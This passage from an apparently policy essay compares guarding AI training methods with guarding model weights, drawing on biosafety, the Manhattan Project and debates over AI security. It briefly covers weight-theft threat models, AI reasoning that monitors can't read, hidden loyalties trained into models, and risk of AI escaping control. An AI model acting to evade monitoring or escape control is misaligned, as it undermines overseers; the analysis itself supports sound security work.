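A shortage of chips can also make a technique more valuable. If a company lost half its chips, a technique that halved the computing power it needed would make up for the loss. Algorithmic secrets would therefore be an attractive target for a state with skilled engineers and a moderate supply of chips.

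A group with very few chips would gain much less from stolen training techniques than a group with many, and would do far better with stolen weights. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the total improvement since 2012 is under 100-fold for small training runs, compared with thousands-fold for the largest, because the innovations that help large runs most do little for small ones.

Running stolen weights takes chips too, and the cost is rising. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of running the best available models grew between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test, because newer models are bigger and reason for longer. A thief can still afford to run one model to answer a few dangerous questions, but needs a data centre to run thousands of copies for research.

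That second thief would benefit from both assets. In Tadepalli's model of automated research, progress accelerates only if both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of that work each chip can do keep growing. Stolen weights could increase the share for a time by giving the thief a model that can do more of the tasks, and stolen techniques for running models with less compute could provide some of the growth in work per chip.

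A training recipe is probably worth more than model weights to a rival that is many months behind and has a large data centre, while weights are worth more to almost everyone else. How much more the recipe is worth to such a rival depends on whether the leader has a real breakthrough that others haven't found, which can't be determined from any public measurement.

### How much progress comes from better data

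Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of methods and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published method for building models and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 method with 2025 data or the reverse, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

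Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Per year, those are reductions of 1.51-fold from data and 1.24-fold from methods. The two gains were largely independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. A thief could therefore probably benefit from stealing either the data or the methods alone.

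Most of these datasets are selections from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl. The 2019 collection held pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The 2025 collection used a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. The gain therefore came mainly from knowing which pages to keep, which is an algorithmic insight in RAND's terms. A thief could take either the filtering method, which is small, or the filtered text, which is huge.

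Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute a much smaller gain to data, a factor of 3 at most. They took this figure from earlier research without running their own experiments on data, and they call it highly uncertain. One large comparison they cite found most older web datasets within a factor of 3 of one another, but its creators credited their own new dataset with a tenfold gain. The estimated gain therefore depends partly on which datasets one compares.

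Patel and Han's result may also not hold for frontier models. They point out that poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can absorb almost everything. They also think better methods helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3's training data also included vast amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, the kinds of material that raise test scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. Part of the apparent progress therefore comes from training data that better matches the tests.

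Training data written by a stronger model can save a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities after training with 3% of the computing power. The 3% excludes the computing power used to train the teacher, which a thief or a distiller doesn't have to supply.

### Whether training data is still mostly public

RAND argued in 2024 that developers have less control over training data than over weights because much of that data comes from public sources or commercial sellers. That is still largely true of the raw text used for pretraining, but not of the data developers now use to teach models to write software, use a computer or solve scientific problems.

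Some of that data is worked answers that companies pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write. Developers also use reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to score the result. An environment might be a copy of a shopping website where the model has to order a particular item and a program checks the basket. Barber and Denain say environments have become central to frontier training, and cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

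Developers buy much of this material from outside suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* explains that copying websites takes a lot of routine programming, so AI companies leave much of it to contractors. Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers of training data, had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024 and worked for all the main developers.

RAND was therefore right that developers don't fully control the data they buy, but this no longer means that a rival can easily get it. A dataset made for one customer isn't for sale to everyone. However, some staff at the contractor that made it know what is in it, and the contractor may have copies on its own systems, where the customer's security level doesn't apply. A rival could also hire the same contractor to make something similar, which might be cheaper and safer than theft.

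Synthetic data is the most private kind of training data because a developer generates it with its own models. It is also the most vulnerable to a theft of weights, because anyone who has the model that generated it can produce more, provided they know what to prompt for and how to filter out bad outputs.

What companies spend on this data shows what it would cost to replace, not how much capability it adds. A billion dollars for environments is about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on computing power for research and development in 2024. Patel and Han did not test expert answers, environments or synthetic data, and they list the value of new high-quality data among the open questions. There is good evidence that companies value private data highly, but little public evidence of how much it improves their models.

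Some of this data also loses value as models improve. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same task. Under a method like this, a model learns nothing more from a task that it solves every time, because no answer is better than the average. A thief with weaker models could still use environments that no longer improve the leader's models.

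Expensive data can be small enough to steal quickly. If a company pays $200 each for 100,000 expert answers of about 1,000 words, it spends $20 million on roughly 600 MB of text. A thief could copy all of it out in less than a day, even with outbound transfers capped at 1 GB a day.

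## What pathogen research and the atomic bomb project show about guarding knowledge

Biologists and bomb designers have both had to guard dangerous materials and the knowledge of how to make them. Biology has detailed rules for containing live viruses and much looser ones for methods and genetic sequences. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, kept its uranium and plutonium but lost its designs to spies. Neither case closely resembles AI, but the differences help show when a stolen method is dangerous by itself.

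### What biosafety levels contain

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the four biosafety levels that laboratories use for infectious agents. Each biosafety level combines working practices, protective equipment and building design. People work at an open bench at BSL-1, while at BSL-4 they wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. Lab Manager stresses that the level comes from an assessment of the risk of particular work, so the same virus may need different levels in different experiments. The American manual that describes the levels, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory.

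These measures keep an organism inside a building but don't cover a paper that explains how to make it more dangerous. A planned overhaul would still focus on containment. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's biosafety rules from engineered genetic material to all biohazards.

American law also controls the genomes of certain dangerous viruses, much as it controls the viruses themselves, because a laboratory can readily turn the genome into the virus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). But those controls apply to DNA or RNA molecules, not to information about their sequence, the order of the letters in the molecule. Scientists routinely put sequences in public databases.

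A genetic sequence is also tiny. The horsepox genome has about 212,000 letters, and each is one of four, so it can be stored in two bits. The whole genome takes about 53 KB, which is closer in size to an algorithmic secret than to a weight file.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Researchers often use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. The US government had funded both projects, and the teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

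The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. In December the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the board had no legal power to stop publication or require changes. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

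The plan to withhold details required somebody to decide who could see the full papers and to send them out, because health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating might have needed to know which mutations to look for. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a member of the board, as saying that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take it on.

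The board met again in March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. For Fouchier's, it voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers were not immediately useful for an attack. They also thought the data could improve monitoring of wild viruses, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought, based on Fouchier's data, that his altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain and could spread, which made the paper "immediately and directly enabling".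 They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve along other paths and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain in time.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The majority still favored some secrecy. They had changed their minds about the danger and about whether details could be withheld, but they said that a recipe for a lethal, airborne virus should stay out of the paper. However, the board was reviewing finished manuscripts about work that one author had already announced. Other laboratories would have learned from even a perfectly redacted paper that the experiment could succeed, much as OpenAI's rivals learned from the release of o1 that reasoning models worked. The board concluded that oversight should begin early in a project.

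### Rebuilding horsepox from ordered DNA

In 2002, researchers in New York rebuilt poliovirus without starting from a live virus, using its published sequence and DNA pieces that anyone could buy. Many scientists thought that poxviruses, whose genomes are far larger, were too difficult to rebuild this way.

In *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, Noyce, Lederman and Evans (2018) reported assembling a live horsepox virus from ten large pieces of synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated it. Almost nobody now has immunity to smallpox. Only two laboratories officially hold the virus, but anyone who could build it from its DNA sequence would not need access to either.

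Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the main danger came from the published information, which makes smallpox easier to create anywhere, rather than from a laboratory accident. The university's biosafety officers had approved the experiment, and the team reported following the Canadian biosafety standard. The NSABB had also found that both bird flu teams worked under rigorous containment. The biosafety rules seem to have worked as intended in all three projects, but they did not address the most serious worry.

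Noyce and colleagues wanted a safer smallpox vaccine and had no access to a natural sample of horsepox. According to Inglesby, the American disease control agency later said it would have shared its own sample. David Evans, who led the work, sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, but the committee heard about the experiment only after it was finished. Several people wrote to the publisher to object, but the publisher's internal committee reviewed the paper and let it go ahead. Inglesby points out that a paper needs only one willing journal to be published.

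Some virologists thought the paper was no great technical advance. Sceptics of the wider threat also argue that a sequence and a written protocol are not enough, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. That objection is reasonable for amateurs but weaker for trained people, and Epstein and colleagues report that many molecular biologists could carry out the horsepox method.

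### American rules in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the government's earlier policies on such research in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, or has another listed result, such as recreating an extinct agent. If a project only might have such a result, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts have warned the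 restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The policy restricts experiments more tightly than the spread of knowledge. Safety plans for risky projects must cover cybersecurity and information sharing, but journals need only consider reviewing papers on such projects more strictly. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The funding ban also doesn't cover research that receives no federal money. Evans worked in Canada with an American drug company, so the policy might not have stopped the horsepox project.

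Rules like these depend on someone recognizing dangerous knowledge before it exists. Epstein reports that the US health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years under the previous policy, yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the research it was meant to cover. An AI company that tried to label its most important algorithmic secrets in advance would face a similar difficulty.

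Controls on ordering DNA are more concrete. On November 5 the White House issued a policy that requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must check who their customers are and screen every order of 50 or more letters for dangerous sequences. Laboratory machines that print DNA may run only jobs that a verified screening system has approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, though bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them.

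Once a genetic sequence is public, nobody can take it back, so the government is trying to control a physical step that people still need in order to use it. The Manhattan Project's leaders similarly hoped to control uranium.

### What the Manhattan Project lost

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what their own job required. Most of the roughly 125,000 people employed at its peak did not know they were working on a bomb. The factories that made the uranium and plutonium, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, were closed sites with guards, badges and censored mail.

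Groves had to compromise at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, argued that scientists couldn't solve the hardest problems without talking to one another, and the laboratory held regular meetings where cleared scientists from different groups discussed their work.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, was already a Soviet source when he arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with a group of British scientists. The British had cleared him despite his communist past, and the Americans relied on their word. He worked on implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it starts a runaway chain reaction. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design.

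Stricter compartments would not have kept the design from Fuchs, because he needed to know it. The project's compartments did limit other spies. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, had seen only parts of the device and gave the Soviet Union rough sketches. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens, independently gave Soviet intelligence an account of implosion. The project, which had several spies at its most sensitive site, is the source of the 0.5% share of spies that Dean used in the AI 2027 forecast.

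Material also leaked, but only in tiny amounts. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, gave a Soviet officer samples of enriched uranium that were too small to make a bomb, whereas a few pages from Fuchs contained a nearly complete design.

#### How much time the spies saved

Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the American project. In 1951, a committee of the US Congress concluded that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. These estimates can't be precise, because they concern a history that didn't happen. If the spies did save one to two years, the first Soviet test would otherwise have come five or six years after Hiroshima instead of four,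 so they shortened the wait by between a fifth and a third.

The saving was limited partly because designing the bomb was a small share of the work. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, of which more than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge and Hanford and only about 4% to Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and chemical plants whatever Fuchs told it, and in 1945 it had very little uranium. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best ore. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb.

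He was badly wrong about the ore. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, thought this had saved about a year. The find may therefore have saved nearly as much time as some estimates attribute to all the espionage. Mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia later supplied much more uranium.

The Soviet leadership also distrusted what its spies sent. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, suspected disinformation and let very few scientists see the reports. The rest repeated calculations whose results Kurchatov could already have looked up. Soviet scientists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful.

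The secrecy around the atomic bomb project helped reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Three years later the bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb worked, and within days the US government published a general account of how it had made the fissile material. The account left out implosion but showed other countries which production methods had succeeded.

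### How far the comparisons hold

| What a thief takes | What the thief must add | Can the thief copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| A virus's genetic sequence | Synthetic DNA, a laboratory and trained staff | Yes |
| A bomb design | Uranium or plutonium, and the industry to make it | Yes |
| Plutonium | A bomb design and precise explosives | No |
| A training recipe | A large cluster of chips, data and engineers | Yes |
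| Model weights | Enough chips to run the model | Yes |

Horsepox offers only limited support for the view that AI companies should guard their methods more closely. A short text gave its readers most of what they needed, but the work cost only about $100,000, according to the headline of a *Science* news story that Inglesby cites, so a leaked method for building a virus could help many small groups. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 cost more than fifty times as much. At that price, a leaked method for training a frontier model helps mainly the few organizations that could nearly train one already.

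A virus's genetic sequence is in some ways more like a weight file than like a training recipe. Both are finished products in the form of information, and someone with fairly modest equipment can turn the sequence into a live virus or the file into a running model. This similarity supports strict protection for weights against groups that want to do harm. The similarity is limited, because a released virus can spread by itself, while a stolen model needs computing power for as long as it runs.

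The atomic comparison is closer for training recipes. A recipe resembles the design Fuchs stole, and advanced chips resemble the uranium and the factories. On that view, the theft of a recipe does real but limited harm to the leader, and the thief's speed depends mostly on its industry. However, the Soviet Union began with almost no nuclear industry, whereas some of the companies that would most like a rival's recipe already run large data centres. They could use a stolen recipe within months, so it might remove a larger share of their delay than Fuchs removed of the Soviet Union's. Two years would also be a very long lead in AI, where the best open models trail closed ones by four to eight months.

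Weights have no good counterpart in the Manhattan Project. Plutonium was safe partly because it was hard to make and easy to keep track of. The first plutonium bombs needed about six kilograms each, so a thief who stole that much would have had enough for only one bomb, and the guards might have noticed the missing metal. A thief who copies a weight file can make any number of further copies, and the owner still has the original. Weights, like plutonium, are expensive to make, but once a thief has copied them, the only remaining bottleneck is the chips to run them.

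## Arguments for and against guarding secrets as strictly as weights

Nearly everyone who writes about AI security wants strong protection for the weights of powerful models, but views on algorithmic secrets range from guarding them like military secrets to publishing almost all of them. People disagree partly about facts, such as how many researchers need to know a technique, and partly about whether the leading company or country would use a longer lead well.

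### Protecting secrets before weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies need security that can stop state attackers from stealing their secrets years before they need it for their weights. He thought China would gain little from GPT-4's weights without the methods used to produce them. But he believed researchers were already working out the methods that would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that a country that stole those methods could use them in every later training run.

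Aschenbrenner estimated that methods became about three times as efficient each year, not counting some gains from post-training. If American companies kept several years of this progress to themselves, he thought the advantage could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He estimated that American export controls on chips raised China's costs perhaps threefold, so leaking a year of secrets would roughly cancel the effect of the controls.

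He also thought companies could defend their secrets. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but probably only dozens at each company needed the details of any given breakthrough. The company could vet and monitor those people closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give all of it away in an hour's conversation. To stop a leading state from stealing the secrets, he wanted government help, with researchers working in secure rooms under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave.

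The figure of dozens is for one breakthrough, and a company has many. Suppose it has 50 important techniques, 40 people know each one, and 0.5% of staff are compromised, which is Dean's starting assumption. Each technique then has about an 18% chance of leaking, so the company should expect to lose about nine of them, which is far from full protection against a state. But if 1,000 people knew all 50 techniques, the company would almost certainly lose them all.

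Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up less well than his argument about access. He expected a few American companies to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, but the best open models are now only four to eight months behind. He could reply that the secrets did leak, but in the best-documented case, reasoning models, OpenAI's own product and announcement showed rivals what to try. A company can't sell a product without showing people what it does.

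### Concentrating on weights

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that protecting AI from sophisticated states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), he rejects that view for weights but largely accepts it for secrets. He suspects that protecting a large share of secrets would not be worthwhile, because a person can remember a secret and pass it on in a sentence or two.

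A major drawback of guarding secrets as strictly as weights is slower research. If a company limits each employee to part of the information about its models and algorithms, fewer people look at each problem, and those left out might include someone who would have spotted the answer. Strict rules could also drive researchers to a competitor. Brundage thinks requiring security clearances for everyone at the leading American companies is unworkable, because those companies depend on so many people who aren't citizens.

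He thinks weights are better suited to strict protection because almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet traffic, which companies keep in heavily guarded systems while billions of people benefit from them. A secret, by contrast, is valuable only because someone with computing power can use it to make better weights or get more out of existing ones.

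That last point is true, but it doesn't show that protecting weights is enough. A rival with a large data centre can use a stolen secret to train its own model, and the original developer's defences then make no difference. Brundage relies partly on export controls to keep rivals short of chips. He does accept that some algorithmic secrets are probably worth protecting for a time.

Newer work offers some support for his optimism about weights. In 2025, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could make full use of frontier models while defending them against the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for protecting models in use from such states, and concludes that companies could build it now with proven technology. The design relies on strict separation between systems and on devices that let data travel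 in only one direction. But it is for running finished models, so it would not protect the researchers who develop the next model.

### How much slower research is worth accepting

Aschenbrenner answers the objection that strict security slows research by comparing two outcomes for the United States. It could research at 90% speed and keep all of its advantage, or research at full speed and have everything stolen immediately. The real outcomes lie somewhere between these two, so the choice is harder than he makes it look.

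If security slows a leader's research by 10%, the leader makes 10.8 months of progress in a year instead of 12, so secrecy helps its lead only if it sets the rival back by more than 1.2 months. A 50% slowdown, which Brundage gives as an example of what no company could accept, would set the leader back six months a year, about as much as the whole gap between closed and open models. This assumes that the rival does its own research. If the rival only copied the leader, slowing the leader would slow the rival too.

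The size of the real slowdown therefore matters, but there is little public evidence about it. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated networks to measure lost productivity, and these might eventually provide some evidence.

Aschenbrenner and Brundage agree that a single company can't realistically tighten security much further than its competitors. Nevo's reasons are that the company would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and would lose ground to rivals that spend less on security. Nevo therefore wants the US government to develop the tools, vetting procedures and buildings for level 5 now, without requiring anyone to use them yet. The plan covers access controls for both weights and algorithmic insights. Having the option wouldn't slow research, although full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

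Waiting to introduce strong defences until just before training a dangerous model works better for weights than for secrets. The defences can protect the model's weights from the start, but not the techniques behind it if those leaked two years earlier. This is the best reason to take Aschenbrenner's order of priorities seriously, even for someone who doubts his estimates.

### Publishing the methods and guarding the weights

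The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, would secure weights against states but publish nearly all AI research. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) is part of a proposed deal in which the United States and China would slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, described "total research transparency" as one of the proposal's founding principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

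Under this proposal, frontier research would happen in data centres that record everything. Weights, some training data and some settings would go into a database that no human could view. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a second database, from which anyone could request information. Anyone could also buy computing power there to run experiments on the latest models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

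The AI Futures Project compares this with three alternatives. The table gives its rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects. The last column applies these estimates to the eight-month doubling rate, at which a year of new methods reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 2.8.

| Option | Who sees the methods | Share that leaks | Saving for a rival from one year of progress |
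|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 2.0-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors, who can go home | 47% | 1.6-fold |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who have to stay on site | 14% | 1.2-fold |
| Ban on large-scale research | Nobody, because there are no new methods | Not applicable | None |

The estimate for full transparency is below 100% because large datasets would stay secret. By these estimates, keeping research inside a secure site lowers the figure by only 20 percentage points if researchers can leave, because they remember the methods. Real secrecy would require them to live on site without outside contact, and the group says only that this "maybe" reaches level 5 for secrets.

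The case for publishing depends heavily on the 47%. If careful vetting could cut that figure to 20%, filtering would look much better. The group says its members are not security experts and would welcome experts' own forecasts. It also believes bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, but *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

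How well the weights would be protected is also uncertain. The proposed limit on outgoing data is about one megabyte a second, or 86 GB a day. At that rate, stealing a 2 TB model would take 23 days, but stealing a copy compressed 100-fold would take less than six hours. The limit is only one layer of defence, and a public record of all outgoing data would help people notice a theft. But a site that answers questions from the whole world needs a far higher limit than the 1 GB a day that makes weights slow to steal.

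None of this is advice for a company acting alone today. The plan deals with leaks mainly by having governments limit the development of new methods. A company that published everything now would help its competitors, and no treaty would restrict how they used the information.

### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Secrecy already makes it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI companies' work is. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a METR employee describes preparing a report on the risk that AI systems escape human control. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish by its connection to that risk. It could ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four answered that they did not use such architectures. But it couldn't ask for a detailed description of their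 training, which might have revealed problems nobody had thought to ask about.

The companies could also remove information before publication. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything that was going into the report, and when others saw it, they raised considerations the small group had missed. During one three-week exercise, the only METR employee involved could not tell even his manager how it was going.

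The companies' lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the answers, so theft was probably not the only concern. A company could tighten its defences against spies and still let outside reviewers see more. If ten reviewers each had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was would be about 5%, which might be an acceptable added risk. The METR employee expects the world to have to settle for a limited system of this kind, because full transparency would wipe out valuable intellectual property and a large part of America's lead.

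Closed research also slows safety work. *On closed-door AI safety research* warns that frontier companies may not publish their safety findings consistently, which could leave other researchers to repeat the work. Secrecy is only one cause, since writing up a small result takes time that researchers may prefer to spend elsewhere. A company guarding its training methods could still publish most of its safety research, although some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.

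Aschenbrenner thinks secrecy helps safety by preserving the leading developer's lead. A developer one or two years ahead could pause for several months to deal with a dangerous model, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time. This argument works only if the leader uses the time. Anthropic has promised to delay development in some circumstances if it clearly leads the field, so a longer lead could matter under its policy.

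The AI Futures Project replies that secrets drive much of the race. In its example, companies might get better results from models whose reasoning people can't read, but those models would be harder to monitor. A company that keeps its methods secret has a reason to try this before a competitor does, whereas if all research is open, competitors can copy the method at once and nobody gains by going first. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* concedes that full openness might discourage companies from testing for bad behaviour, because they couldn't hide embarrassing results.

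### Who would hold the power

If one company keeps a large lead in methods, it may control the world's most capable AI systems. The AI Futures Project worries that the company could use them to dominate its competitors or a government, or that a government could take control of them for the same purpose. Publishing methods would help companies in several countries keep up. Developers would also find it harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model, because outsiders could inspect each step of the training.

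Strict secrecy makes such abuse easier to hide. Dean forecasts that only about 100 people will have access to the leading company's newest methods by the end of 2027. A group that small may contain few spies but also few people willing to report wrongdoing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected whistleblower channels from the second insight level upwards. These would help only if the whistleblower knew enough to recognize a problem, and compartmentalization limits what each person knows.

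Aschenbrenner answers that leaks don't necessarily spread power to people who will use it well. He mainly fears that the Chinese government will get AGI, and he also mentions Russia, Iran and North Korea. His argument will be more persuasive to people who trust the American government to oversee its companies. Publishing methods alone does little for a small country without chips, but the transparency plan would also let anyone buy time on the frontier data centres.

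### Restricting only the dangerous insights

A company could choose to protect only the insights that make particular harms easier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a technique that improves medical reasoning has very different consequences from one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. They suggest paying special attention to the post-training and deployment methods that small teams can apply to public weights with few resources.

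Guarding only the insights specific to dangerous capabilities would avoid most of the harm to research and openness, but many of the most valuable insights are general. The reinforcement learning that made models better at mathematics also made them better at writing software, which often makes them better at hacking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society benefits when general improvements spread, and they leave that judgement to others. They suggest weighing an insight's potential for harm against the chance that someone else will discover it, the competitive situation and the overall pace of AI development.

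Restricting only specialized insights makes sense if the main worry is terrorists, who can't train a frontier model and would benefit most from a cheap way to adapt one. But it would leave most of what a rival state would want unprotected, since a state with large data centres could use almost any efficient training method. Experience in biology also suggests that companies would struggle to recognize every dangerous insight before it spread.

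### What outsiders can check

One clear advantage of basing a security scale on weights is that testers can try to steal them, and if they get the file out, the defences have failed. Brundage wants well-funded teams to attack companies' defences repeatedly. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military agencies use break-ins, deception and employees' login details.

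A test of how well secrets are protected is harder to interpret. The testers could try to learn a technique by chatting with researchers at a conference, but someone would have to judge whether what they heard was valuable. If they learned nothing, a more skilful spy might still have succeeded. A scale based on weights therefore measures something definite, though it leaves out a lot.

Outsiders can't easily check the claims about weights either. In May 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* criticized Anthropic for narrowing its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt noted that outsiders didn't know what fraction of employees had this access. If most of the research staff did, the company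 had excluded a large part of the insider threat.

A security level for model weights can falsely reassure readers in two ways. They may think it covers the whole company, and the company may have defined the threat to its weights more narrowly than they realize. Adding algorithmic secrets to the scale would fix only the first problem.

### When AI does the research

Automated research could make secrets easier to protect in some respects. If AI systems design and run most experiments, fewer people need to know the results. Dean forecasts that this will reduce the number of people with access from 2,000 to about 100. More of the company's knowledge would also be on servers instead of in people's heads, so the company could log and restrict access to it. A cap on outgoing data would still do little to protect secrets, because a model's notes on a successful experiment are text files small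 enough to fit under it.

But an AI research assistant that can search a company's files could leak secrets to staff who aren't authorized to see them, as coding assistants already can. The company can reduce this risk by giving the assistant the same permissions as the person using it.

It is much harder to control what a model learned in training. Intelligence agencies limit each analyst to the secrets they need, and Fortune (2026) asks what happens if every analyst's AI assistant has learned all of them. If an AI company trained one research assistant on the work of all its teams, a thief who stole that assistant's weights could get secrets from every team.

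The weights of a model that can do AI research would also be valuable for the discoveries the model could make. Aschenbrenner says he worries most about China stealing such a model just before progress accelerates, because China could then automate its own research even if it had been far behind. He adds that companies will want to run these models on the chips that normally serve customers, and that those data centres may be less well protected than the ones used for training.

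Faster research would also change the value of secrets. At the eight-month doubling rate, one month of secrets reduces the computing power a rival needs by a factor of about 1.09. If AI made methods improve ten times as fast, one month of secrets would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. But the leader would make another gain of that size the next month, so a single theft would soon lose its value. A spy who sent out new findings every week would be far more useful to the rival than one who stole a single large archive.

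Automating AI research weakens the case for putting secrets first. Before automation, stolen weights soon become outdated, while stolen methods stay useful. Once a model can do research, its weights are also a source of new methods, so they need the strictest protection. A company whose AI had made research ten times as fast would probably want level 5 for its weights first. It would need similar protection for its secrets soon afterwards, along with controls against internal misuse of its models.

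### One scale, separate scales or labels

RAND's July 2026 study seems to have received no detailed published response yet, so the choice between remedies has had little public debate. The simplest remedy would be to extend the security levels for weights to everything an AI company needs to protect, as the draft standard for level 5 partly does with its list of critical assets. A law could then refer to a single level for all of these assets.

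It is hard to give a single grade to a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. If the grade is 4, it has the same fault as the present scale, which doesn't reflect how well insights are protected. If it is 2, a regulator worried about terrorists running a stolen model will think the weights are badly protected. To raise its grade, the company might then spend heavily on guarding techniques that rivals are about to discover anyway.

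Separate scales avoid this by reporting both numbers. They also let a company choose different levels for different threats, which RAND allows. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide which insights need protection, so a company could list only a few minor techniques and claim level 4 for insights. Training data and chip designs would still have no scale.

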